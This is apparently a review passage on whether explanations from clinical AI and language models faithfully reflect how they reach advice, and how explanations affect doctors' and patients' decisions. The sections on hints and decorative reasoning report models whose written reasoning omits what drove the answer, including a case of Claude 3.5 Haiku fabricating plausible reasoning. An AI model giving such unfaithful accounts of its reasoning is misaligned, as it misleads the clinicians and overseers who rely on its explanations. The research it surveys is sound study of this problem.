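Suppose a hospital's language model reads the record of a 67-year-old woman with stage III cancer to choose between intensive and milder chemotherapy. It recommends the milder one and explains that her age and reduced kidney function make intensive chemotherapy too risky. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a tester runs the original record and three altered versions 100 times each.

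| Record | Milder treatment advised | Original reasons that mention the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 of 100 | |
| Age changed to 57 | 31 of 100 | 91 of 100 |
| Kidney function changed to normal | 66 of 100 | 96 of 100 |
| Note that she lives alone removed | 28 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

The explanation correctly cites the patient's age as a reason for the advice. It also nearly always cites her kidney results, but changing them to normal in her record alters the advice so little that the difference could be chance. Living alone affects the advice about as much as her age does, yet the explanation hardly ever mentions it. A doctor might agree that living alone should matter, since nobody would be there if she developed a fever at night. But if the explanation leaves it out, nobody will think to ask whether her sister could stay with her.

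Records often repeat facts, which may also explain the kidney result. Her kidney disease might appear as a laboratory value, as a diagnosis and in a specialist's letter. If the tester corrects only the laboratory value, the other two entries can keep the advice the same. The test likewise misses many small effects, such as those of the seventy minor characteristics in the chemotherapy case. Testing every fact also takes many runs. With 350 facts and 100 runs for each, explaining one patient's advice takes 35,000 runs.

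A quicker option is to ask the model what would have changed its advice. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats answering this question as a separate ability from explaining the current advice, and warns that a model may do well at one and poorly at the other. The tester can at least use the model's reply to choose which change to try first.

### Advice that changes with a patient's label

Most of the large medical studies test only whether a fact about the patient changes the advice. Omar and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) collected more than 1.7 million outputs from nine language models on emergency cases. The models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ towards invasive procedures or mental health assessments, according to the summary in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (Saravi, Winkler and colleagues,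 2026).

Gandhi and Balas asked a version of GPT-5 to choose between two patients for a scarce resource, such as an early appointment with a specialist. The instructions stated that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. From 30,618 choices, they estimate that the model would choose a patient labelled Indigenous over an otherwise identical White patient 81% of the time, and a patient with a high-status job over an hourly worker only 31% of the time. An ethics committee could defend some of these preferences only if it knew about them.

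These effects are probably much larger than in ordinary use, because a model that has to choose between two clinically identical patients has little besides the labels to decide on. Saravi and colleagues found far smaller effects when they gave 705 dental X-rays, with different labels for race and sex, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. For example, labelling a patient Hispanic raised the invasiveness of the treatment GPT-5.4 recommended by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to moving one patient in twenty up a step. The choice of model mattered more than any label, since the three models agreed on the diagnosis little more often than chance.

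The same label can also have opposite effects in different models. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* tested seven older models on emergency triage. Llama 3.1 gave American Indian men the highest priority of any group, and Claude 3 Haiku gave them the lowest. So a hospital that has checked one model can't assume the result holds for the model that replaces it.

Gandhi and Balas collected a choice and two priority scores, and Saravi and colleagues had the models fill in a fixed form. Neither group asked for written reasons. The results are evidence that labels can influence advice, but they don't show whether an explanation would have mentioned that influence.

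### Cited facts that change nothing

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested for the opposite fault, citing facts that made no difference to the answer. They gave six models 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and had each model name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the cited concepts, ranging from 13% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 33% for a version of DeepSeek-R1.

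In one question, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini answered that she would have low parathyroid hormone, citing her facial features and heart defect. Deleting the heart defect from the question changed the answer, but deleting the facial features did not. Bolla and colleagues conclude that the facial features were a rationalisation. But the heart defect may have been enough by itself to produce the same answer, in which case the facial features could still have contributed to the original one.

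Bolla and colleagues' most surprising result was that deletions changed 21% of correct answers but 40% of wrong ones. They suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. Another possible explanation is that an easy question often contains several clues that each point to the right answer, so deleting one doesn't change the answer.

Random variation may also explain some of the changed answers. OpenBioLLM-8B gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs of an unchanged question. If the deletion test used the same random setting, random variation alone could account for all of the 28% of deletions that changed its answer. MedGemma-27B gave the same answer in 96% of repeated runs, so the deletions themselves probably caused most of the changes seen in 23% of its tests.

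### Reasoning that ignores an edit

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared language models' written reasoning with their answers. They edited exam questions by changing the patient's age or sex, negating a finding or reversing its severity. Across the 11 open models whose reasoning they could read, 72.9% of these edits neither changed the answer nor were mentioned in the reasoning.

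One question was which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and gave the same answer.

Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of them, so keeping the same answer after an edit is usually not a mistake. An explanation can also reasonably leave out a new age or sex that doesn't affect the answer, so the 72.9% figure probably overstates how often the reasoning is misleading. The mountain sickness example is worse than an omission, because the explanation describes a different condition from the one in the question.

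Xu and colleagues also altered the reasoning, for instance by cutting it short or replacing a decisive word, and had the model continue from there. Accuracy barely changed, and it didn't fall when they didn't ask for reasoning at all. This is fairly strong evidence that these models didn't need the written steps to answer exam questions. The written steps could matter more when comparing treatments across a long record, which may require more intermediate work. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that, outside medicine, answers depend more on the written reasoning when problems are computationally demanding or when developers have trained the model specifically to reason.

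### Hints in the question

General tests often add a hint to the question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the answer, researchers check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the hint. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) uses this method because a model's full internal process may be too complex to establish, while the effect of one hint is easy to measure.

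Models trained to reason at length seem to do better on this test. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but the comparison covered only hints about the user's beliefs. The paper also cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If the same pattern holds for medical records, an assistant might mention a colleague's note when contradicting it but not when following it.

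Anthropic researchers examined the internal computation of one of the company's own models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* recounts that they found cases in which the model made up plausible reasoning for an answer it had been given. The fabrication was visible in the computation but not in the text, so a doctor reading the explanation could not have noticed it.

A reply cited in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) disputes the use of hints to test faithfulness. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because the written steps may have contributed to the answer even if something else did too. But the omitted influence could be the one a patient would have challenged.

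### Which models researchers have checked

| Study | Models | What it checked |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and Balas | GPT-5 (chat version, October 2025) | Choices and priority scores |
| Saravi and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Recommendations |
| Bolla and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, DeepSeek-R1 (32B version), MiniMax-M2.5, MedGemma-27B, OpenBioLLM-8B | Cited concepts and answers |
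| Xu and colleagues | 11 open models with 7 to 14 billion weights | Written reasoning and answers |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Answers only, because the reasoning was unavailable |

The studies in the table that tested the newest models did not examine written reasons. None of the studies in the table tested GPT-5.5 Instant or GPT-5.6 Sol, the models OpenAI names for its consumer health product, and none used a patient's whole record. The low scores of small models on exam questions are therefore weak evidence about current products. But better answers from newer models would not be enough to show that their explanations are more faithful.

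Training on medical text doesn't seem to solve the problem. In Xu and colleagues' study, HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical reasoning model, ignored edits 80% of the time. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) replaced treatments in medical evidence with others and found that medical training had not made a HuatuoGPT model more sensitive to the change.

### A new prompt, note or model version

A model can change its advice for a patient even when her medical facts stay the same. Bolla and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to reword each exam question without changing the clinical details. MedGemma-27B kept its answer for 90% of the reworded questions and OpenBioLLM-8B for 49%. Some of the changes in answers are random variation, and some rewordings may have lost information. In the newborn's case, the version that changed the answer refers to "distinct facial features", which is vaguer than a small jaw and a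 cleft palate.

Saravi and colleagues found that some models' outputs differed between prompts with no fields for race and sex and prompts in which both fields read "Not stated". The order of the information also matters. In Gandhi and Balas's comparisons, GPT-5 chose whichever patient came first 76.6% of the time. Hospital staff who redesign a form or rearrange a prompt could therefore change the advice without meaning to.

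Adding a note can change the advice even if the note is irrelevant. Xu and colleagues made both clinically meaningful edits and harmless ones, such as adding an unrelated fact or rephrasing a step of the reasoning. Judging by their published scores, Mistral-7B changed its answer after about 20% of the harmless edits and 22% of the clinically meaningful ones. Random sampling doesn't explain these changes, because the models were set to always pick the most likely token. ChatGPT's advice can also depend on earlier conversations, because it can save memories from them and use these to personalise later responses. A patient who once mentioned a fear of hospitals might get different suggestions from someone with an identical record.

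The company may also replace the model. Gandhi and Balas used the name "gpt-5-chat-latest", which refers to whatever version OpenAI currently assigns to it, so someone repeating their test might unknowingly use a different model. Saravi and colleagues logged the exact version for each request. A hospital should do the same and save the full prompt with the answer. It can't keep a copy of a commercial model as it can with its own, so once the company withdraws a version, the hospital can't rerun it to test an old explanation. To catch unannounced changes, staff could run the same invented patients through the system every week and compare the advice.

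### What a citation lets a doctor check

Written reasons can still be useful if the doctor treats them as an argument for the advice and not as an account of how the model reached it. If the assistant cites a kidney result from March and a dosing guideline, she can check that the result belongs to this patient, that nobody has repeated the test since, and that the guideline applies. If all of this is correct, she has a good reason for the milder treatment, even if the kidney result did not influence the model.

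A patient's record may be wrong. OpenAI warns that a drug can remain listed after the patient has stopped taking it. A link to that outdated entry would work but support the wrong conclusion. OpenAI advises users to check important details against the original source.

Citations are less useful for detecting what an explanation omits. The assistant could cite three accurate entries that favour the milder treatment and leave out a recent fitness test that favours the intensive one. The doctor can ask for the entries that count against the advice and check those too, but that list may also be incomplete. In the invented case, the citations to the patient's age and kidney function could all be correct without revealing that the note about living alone had changed the advice.

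## What doctors and patients say they need to know

A doctor can check the facts that a system cites, but she may have other questions, such as whether the system suits her patient. Interviews and surveys are a good way to find out what people want from an explanation, but it takes an experiment to establish whether getting it would improve their decisions.

### The characteristics behind an alarm

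Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. The six from intensive care imagined a model warning them of an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected. The four from the emergency department imagined a model ranking a patient who seemed generally well as high-risk. The researchers asked the clinicians how they would check the warning and what they would want to know about the system.

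The clinicians repeatedly said they needed to know which characteristics had produced the result. They wanted to compare these with their own judgement, especially when they disagreed with the model, and they expected this information for the individual patient as well as for patients in general. A junior clinician explained that an unexplained number would carry less weight in a decision than one whose meaning was clear.

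Doctors also wanted to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues, so they asked for explanations based on characteristics that agree with current medical evidence. A model trained on broad records can't always provide these. In the Essen cancer network, for example, gastritis counts as favourable. An explanation that mentions this is faithful to the model, but no doctor could use it to justify a treatment.

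In the two scenarios, a list of what mattered could be fairly short, because the cardiac arrest model used vital signs and the emergency model used information from triage. The same clinicians asked for brief explanations that suggest what to do next. Such requests are often harder to meet. A model like the Essen network spreads its contributions over more than a hundred characteristics, so an explanation can hardly be both brief and complete.

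Opinions on other kinds of explanation were more mixed. The clinicians thought similar past patients could help with a diagnosis, but not when they had to act quickly. They regarded a confidence score as a sort of explanation, and suggested that the system report only predictions with very high confidence, because staff already receive too many alerts. All ten were familiar with machine-learning tools, so their views may not be typical of other doctors.

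### Whether the model suits the patient

*Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) reports interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024. All the clinicians worked at academic or specialised centres and had some experience with AI. The researchers also invited 18 others who did not take part, mostly for lack of time or without giving a reason.

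The interviews covered what information the clinicians received about AI models and what they would prefer to receive. Participants then commented on three ways of describing the same model:

- a Model Card, a short summary intended mainly for developers
- Model Facts, a summary for clinicians based on the fact boxes used for drugs
- TRIPOD-AI, a checklist for scientific papers about prediction models

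Most participants wanted to compare their patient with the patients in the training data. They also asked for accuracy measures that were more useful in practice than AUC, which did not help them much, and for specific warnings about when not to use the model. Mingels illustrates the need for such warnings with INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of recurrence in breast cancer patients who have completed curative treatment. Its recommendations were inadequate when used to choose the first treatment. A list of each input's contribution would not have exposed this mistake, because the list could have accurately described a model that was wrong for the purpose.

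*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels, 2026) reanalyses the same interviews and finds that the clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about guidance on how to use a result and act on it in their normal work. The AI experts put more emphasis on technical characteristics and performance measures.

The clinicians in the Dutch study and the Toronto interviews were answering different questions, so their answers do not necessarily conflict. Those in Toronto had to deal with a surprising warning about one patient, while those in the Netherlands were discussing documents that describe a model as a whole. A doctor might well want to know a model's intended population before she first uses it, and which characteristics mattered when it later gives an unexpected result. The Dutch study is therefore weak evidence against showing how characteristics contributed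 to an individual patient's result.

*Towards HCXAI* (Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez) reports similar findings from six interviews and 41 questionnaires. Healthcare professionals ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in whether they trust a system, but they also consistently asked for explanations.

The need for an explanation also depends on the decision. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a nurse says that advice to move a patient to another bed needs less explaining than a diagnosis of pneumonia, which doctors can confuse with another lung disease. Rahman (2026) concludes from these interviews that explanations matter most for initial trust and become less important as users gain experience. That is reasonable if the model stays the same. But if a hospital retrains it, staff who no longer read the explanations will be slow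 to notice that the basis for its recommendations has changed.

### Preferring a plausible explanation

In the same interviews, a senior neonatal doctor preferred one explanation method because "it fits with my ground truth". Seven participants wanted explanations that fit their own way of thinking, and four said that a plausible explanation could support or challenge their view.

An explanation can fit a doctor's view without accurately describing how the model reached its result. Suppose one explanation attributes a patient's risk to her stage and age, while another lists her gastritis as lowering it. Most doctors would probably prefer the first, but if the model did use the gastritis, the first omits something the doctor should know. A hospital that chooses an explanation method based on doctors' preferences may therefore choose the one that best hides the model's unexpected uses of patient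 data.

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* compared contributions, counterfactuals and rules as ways to explain a model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate. All three increased clinicians' trust in the model and their understanding of it. This suggests that doctors welcome explanations, but it does little to help a hospital choose which kind to use.

In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain its diagnosis. Yet half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses that the researchers included, despite the explanations. Doctors who want an explanation evidently won't always use it to catch an error.

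People can also benefit from information without feeling that they understand more. In a controlled study of 272 participants (Wang, 2026, *Beyond Confidence Scores*), information about a system's performance on similar earlier cases improved decisions, but participants did not report understanding the system better. A survey that measured only perceived understanding would have missed this benefit.

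### Causes and counterfactuals

*Explainable AI in healthcare* points out that the relevant explanations are causal for many of the people involved. The available methods instead mostly describe how a model reaches its prediction.

Doctors and patients may also differ in which explanations they like. In the clinical scenario study *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients both valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations.

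These two preferences could easily lead to a misunderstanding. A patient who wants to know the cause of her risk may hear "If your CRP had been normal, the system would not have advised chemotherapy" and conclude that lowering her CRP would help keep the cancer away, although the sentence describes only what the model would have recommended.

Using stand-ins for patients is a further limitation, because someone imagining an illness does not have to live with the decision. A real patient might care more about side effects or about whether the laboratory made a mistake.

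An earlier student thesis, *Assessing Doctor and Patient explanation and information needs of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Kazokas, 2024), found a different preference using a scenario about a low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour. Patients preferred long explanations that described mechanisms, while doctors preferred brief causal ones and were less satisfied overall. In response to open questions about what they needed, patients wanted to understand their illness and treatment options, and doctors focused on background knowledge and which other diagnoses were possible. A single explanation of the same prediction is unlikely to suit both groups.

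People's satisfaction with a counterfactual explanation is a poor guide to whether they understood it. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites research in which these explanations improved understanding but did not always increase satisfaction. It also cites a study in which they increased satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's ability to predict what the system would do.

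### What patients want to be told

Large surveys of patients mostly cover the use of AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) found that 60% of American adults would be uncomfortable if their doctor used AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% would be comfortable. Adults under 30 were the least comfortable age group, so unfamiliarity with new technology doesn't seem to fully explain the discomfort.

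CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* reports on a June 2026 survey of more than 3,400 people. A Pew researcher told CBS that people consider it extremely important for their healthcare provider to tell them about any use of AI. Yet 46% of respondents did not know whether AI had ever played a part in their care. Patients can't ask how a model contributed to a recommendation if they don't know one was used. An opinion article, The Korea Times' *Medical AI needs bedside manners* (2026), cites figures suggesting that 80% of patients want clearer information about AI's benefits and risks, but only 55% of professionals who use AI inform their patients.

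Another American survey, of 5,330 adults by West Health and Gallup, suggests that patients are more relaxed about AI. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports that 56% would be comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could change or override them.

| Who makes the decision | Comfortable for medical images | Comfortable for medication |
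|---|---|---|
| Doctor, with some assistance from AI | 52% | 45% |
| AI, but a doctor can override it | 53% | 49% |
| AI, with no doctor involved | 13% | 11% |

Fewer people may have been comfortable in Pew's survey because its question did not state who would have the final say. Patients seem to care much more about whether a doctor can override the AI than about which of them decides first. But an override protects a patient only if the doctor can recognise bad advice. Patients who rely on it therefore need the doctor to have enough information to do so, even if they never want an explanation themselves.

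Doctors may misjudge what patients would accept. In a separate survey of 1,007 clinicians, only 36% of doctors thought most of their patients would be comfortable with the override arrangement.

These figures are much better evidence about Americans' general attitudes than a dozen interviews, but they don't measure how much detail a patient would want about one recommendation. Some patients may want only the main reason, while others may want to review the whole record because they suspect an old diagnosis is wrong.

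### A display for a long list

A system can meet these different wishes by showing a short explanation first and letting the reader open the details. The Dutch participants asked for this layered format inside the software that clinicians already use. Barda and colleagues designed a display of this kind for individual predictions in *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations*.

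The top of the display shows the patient's predicted risk and a baseline risk for comparison. Below these, a chart shows how much each group of characteristics contributes to the predicted risk. Holding the cursor over a group opens a box listing its characteristics. A table gives each characteristic's value and contribution, and graphs show laboratory results and vital signs over time. Selecting a characteristic in the chart highlights it in the table and brings up the relevant graph.

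In the chemotherapy case with forty minor characteristics, the doctor would first see the five group totals. She could then open the laboratory results to see their twenty separate contributions. The first view would be short enough to read, and all forty characteristics would still be available.

The graphs can expose errors that the contributions would not. Suppose the patient's haemoglobin has been close to 9 grams per decilitre for weeks, and the latest result is 14 because the laboratory mixed up two samples. The contribution of that result might be as small as the other nineteen, but the jump would be obvious on the graph. The doctor would see it only if she opened that graph, and nothing about the contribution would prompt her to.

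The display also makes calculated characteristics easier to read. A model may use the slope of a patient's blood test results or the change since the lowest result, but these numbers mean little in a table. Barda and colleagues describe such trends in words, such as saying that creatinine has risen since its minimum. They also mark on the graph which measurements the calculation used.

Larger records would need more levels of grouping. The Essen network uses 71 laboratory results, so opening the laboratory group would produce another list too long to read. The designers could divide the group into kidney, liver and blood count results. The first chart should also show each group's increases and decreases separately, because otherwise a doctor would have no obvious reason to open a group whose effects cancel out.

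A hospital would also have to add the decision rule and the model version, and explain which people the baseline risk describes. Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, suggest explaining the baseline in a familiar way, by showing a patient's data beside those of a comparable group. They reviewed 43 papers on displays for health professionals and found that the reasons for some common designs came mainly from the designers' own views, so they interviewed 12 health professionals about those designs. Only eight of the 43 papers dealt with treatment planning, while 29 dealt with clinical diagnosis, and the review excluded systems for patients.

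Hospitals can record which parts of a display doctors open. If few doctors open the laboratory group to see its details, most are in effect working from the five totals.

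## Experiments on how explanations change doctors' decisions

Most doctors say they want explanations, but explanations may not improve their decisions. An experiment can measure whether doctors follow the advice (acceptance), say they trust the system, make correct judgements (accuracy), and notice when the advice is wrong. One of these measures can rise while another falls. For example, a doctor who follows every suggestion has perfect acceptance but never catches an error, and she is exactly as accurate as the system.

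### The I3LUNG study

The European research project I3LUNG is developing a tool to predict which patients with advanced lung cancer will benefit from immunotherapy, drugs that help the immune system attack a tumour. *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version with ten lung cancer experts and ten general oncologists or trainees. Each doctor assessed ten of 100 past patients, and each patient was assessed by one expert and one non-expert, for a total of 200 assessments.

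The doctors first used the patient's data to predict whether immunotherapy would control the disease (the tumour would shrink or at least not progress) and how long the patient would live. They then made both predictions again with the model's output and two SHAP charts, one for that patient and one for patients in general. They had learned to read the charts from video tutorials.

Sensitivity, here the share of patients with disease control whom the doctors identified correctly, rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and accuracy rose from 0.57 to 0.65.

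| Actual outcome | Assessments | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease controlled | 130 | 94 | 113 |
| Disease not controlled | 70 | 20 | 16 |
| Total | 200 | 114 | 129 |

A doctor could have reached an accuracy of 0.65 by predicting disease control for everyone, which would have been right in 130 of the 200. Part of the rise in sensitivity came from doctors predicting disease control more often, about 167 times instead of 144. But the tool did add information, since on balance 19 of those 23 extra predictions were right. Prelaj and colleagues value the higher sensitivity because doctors would overlook fewer patients who could benefit from immunotherapy. The tool did not help doctors identify the patients for whom immunotherapy would not work, who might be better off with another treatment.

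The doctors' survival estimates improved only slightly with the tool. They chose among five ranges, from under six months to two years or more, and picked the right one in 16.5% of assessments without the tool and 22.5% with it. Choosing a range at random would be right 20% of the time.

The doctors adopted 74.5% of the tool's correct suggestions about disease control. The experts also adopted 72.2% of its incorrect suggestions, and the non-experts 63.6%. These percentages seem to cover only cases in which the doctor had at first disagreed with the tool. If so, the published results fit 76 disagreements, with the doctors switching to the tool's answer in 35 of the 47 cases where it was right and 20 of the 29 where it was wrong.

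The doctors therefore gave up correct answers almost as readily as wrong ones. They improved mainly because the tool was right in most disagreements, and there is little sign that the charts helped them recognise its mistakes. The difference between experts and non-experts could easily be due to chance, since it appears to be based on 18 wrong suggestions for experts and 11 for non-experts.

Experts and non-experts also agreed with each other more often after seeing the output. Their agreement on disease control rose from 0.11 to 0.48, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, because two doctors who follow the same tool will agree even when it is wrong. A second opinion would then be less likely to catch an error.

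No group saw the model's output without the charts, so the study can't show whether the explanation helped doctors more than the prediction alone. Some of the improvement could also come from looking at the same patient twice. Prelaj and colleagues plan a randomised trial, which could measure the explanation's effect if one group of doctors receives the output without it.

The tool was also much simpler than the project's data would have allowed. I3LUNG collected more than 11,000 fields of patient data, as well as CT scans, tissue images and genetic tests. Two groups of oncologists, working separately, both selected the same 227 characteristics, and two senior oncologists reduced these to nine:

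- sex, smoking and general fitness
- PD-L1, a protein that doctors measure in the tumour to help choose immunotherapy
- metastases in the bones, liver or brain (three characteristics)
- two blood values, LDH and the ratio of two types of white blood cell

Leaving out the rest seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. When software chose from the 227 characteristics instead, the results did not differ significantly. Adding images improved predictions in repeated tests within the training data, but not consistently in new patients.

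The small number of inputs limits how far the study's results apply to broad patient data. A doctor can read a chart with nine bars in full, whereas 114 characteristics make up 90% of the contributions in the Essen cancer network. The doctors in the study also had information that the model lacked. In both rounds, they saw further clinical facts, a CT image for 35 of the patients and a tissue image for 42.

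### Explanations compared with advice alone

To isolate the effect of an explanation, researchers must compare decisions made with the advice alone to decisions made with the advice and its explanation, using either separate groups of doctors or the same doctors under both conditions. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Nine sonographers and one obstetrician in training estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation matched parts of the image to parts of training images, much like the bird-classifying network that Rudin describes.

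Nicolson and colleagues distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They measured reliance by how far participants moved from their own estimate towards the model's. If a sonographer first estimates 200 days, the model estimates 220 and she settles on 213, she has moved 13 of the 20 days towards the model's estimate, a weight of 0.65. They counted reliance as appropriate if a participant relied on the model when its estimate was better than hers, or didn't rely on it when its estimate was worse.

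| Measure | Alone | With the estimate | With the estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Weight given to the model's estimate | | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| "I trust the algorithm", from 1 to 5 | | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Appropriate reliance | | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The estimate itself made a large difference. Adding the explanation made participants significantly more confident, but none of the other changes between the last two columns was statistically significant. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Everyone also saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the small improvement. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so participants would have done better on average by copying its estimates.

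These averages conceal large differences between people. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Those who said the explanations had helped them were generally the ones whose estimates had improved. However, age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital would probably have to test its doctors with and without explanations to find out which of them should see them.

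Ultrasound images are very different from a list of patient characteristics, but a 2025 experiment in npj Digital Medicine came closer to the situation of a doctor with a SHAP chart. It compared a system's results alone, with a SHAP chart, and with both the chart and a clinical explanation in words. Doctors followed the advice most closely when they had the chart and the clinical explanation, and least closely when they had only the results. This is good evidence that an explanation can increase acceptance, especially if someone translates the numbers into medical terms. But higher acceptance is an improvement only if doctors follow good advice more often without also following more bad advice, and the I3LUNG results give reason to doubt that this happens automatically.

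The most encouraging result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), who gave physicians radiology cases with a diagnosis suggested by a language model. Physicians who also saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2% more accurate than those who saw no explanation, and 9.7% more accurate than those who saw a list of alternative diagnoses. The list therefore seems to have been no better than no explanation, so the form of an explanation can matter as much as whether there is one.

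Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. This could be true even if the explanation was not faithful, because a radiologist can check each written step against the image and notice an error.

The results of two reviews from 2026 seem to conflict on whether explanations usually help. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies that measured performance. Explanations improved it in five, had no effect in six and made it worse in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports positive effects on diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies.

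The difference probably comes largely from what each study compared. According to the imaging review, most of its studies measured doctors' accuracy before and after they received help from the AI. In one example, accuracy in neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI system that included explanations. This kind of comparison counts any effect of the prediction as an effect of the explanation. In the ultrasound experiment, it would have shown an improvement of 9.2 days, of which 7.8 came from the estimate alone.

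The reviews' findings also differ on trust. In the imaging review, trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments. In the broader review, attitudes related to trust improved in four of ten studies, worsened in three and did not change in three. But some of the falls in trust occurred when the system explained incorrect advice, which doctors should trust less, so a hospital that judged explanations by how much they raise trust would count a desirable result as a failure.

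### When the advice is wrong

An explanation could protect patients by showing doctors when a system's reasoning doesn't make sense. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with deliberately biased models. Hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw explanations with the models' predictions and 231 did not.

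Jabbour and colleagues found that predictions and explanations from a standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. Predictions from a biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not mitigate the harm. However, the explanations only marked parts of a chest X-ray, which shows the areas that influenced a prediction but not what the model detected there or why it mattered. A list of patient characteristics and their contributions might have exposed some biases more clearly, for example by showing an implausibly large contribution from age. The experiment is also several years old, so it provides little evidence about the written explanations that newer systems give.

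In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared written explanations with older kinds. They randomly assigned participants to see a model's prediction alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map of the image, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a text written by GPT-4V, an older language model that can process images. In one part of the study, 623 people without medical training judged whether a photograph showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw ten correct predictions and two wrong ones.

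| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the model was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| With written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The written explanation helped the most overall but did the most harm when the model was wrong. It seems to have made people follow the model more often, whether the model was right or wrong, so its overall benefit depends on how often the model is right. If half the predictions had been wrong and people had reacted the same way, the written explanation would have lowered accuracy by about 4 points and the prediction alone by 3. An experiment with few wrong predictions can make an explanation look beneficial even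 if it makes people worse at catching errors.

The texts rarely described features that were not in the image. More often, they applied real diagnostic criteria to ambiguous features. In one case, the model misclassified an unusual mole as a melanoma, and the text said that the mole's two halves did not match. A reader without training could not have known that this was weak evidence.

Doctors reacted differently in the other main part of the study, which asked 153 primary care doctors to name the skin disease in a photograph without giving them answers to choose from. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without help, and the model's predictions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Xu and colleagues report that experienced doctors benefited whether or not the model was right. The doctors did best when they saw only the prediction, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights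 Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, which describes the version of the study published in Nature Medicine in August 2026.

This is some evidence that medical training protects against bad explanations, but the doctors' low starting accuracy weakens it, because a doctor who would have been wrong anyway loses no accuracy by following wrong advice. In I3LUNG, where the doctors were often right at first, even experts gave up many correct answers. Nicolson and colleagues also cite a study of antidepressant choice in which explanations of incorrect predictions made clinicians' treatment decisions worse.

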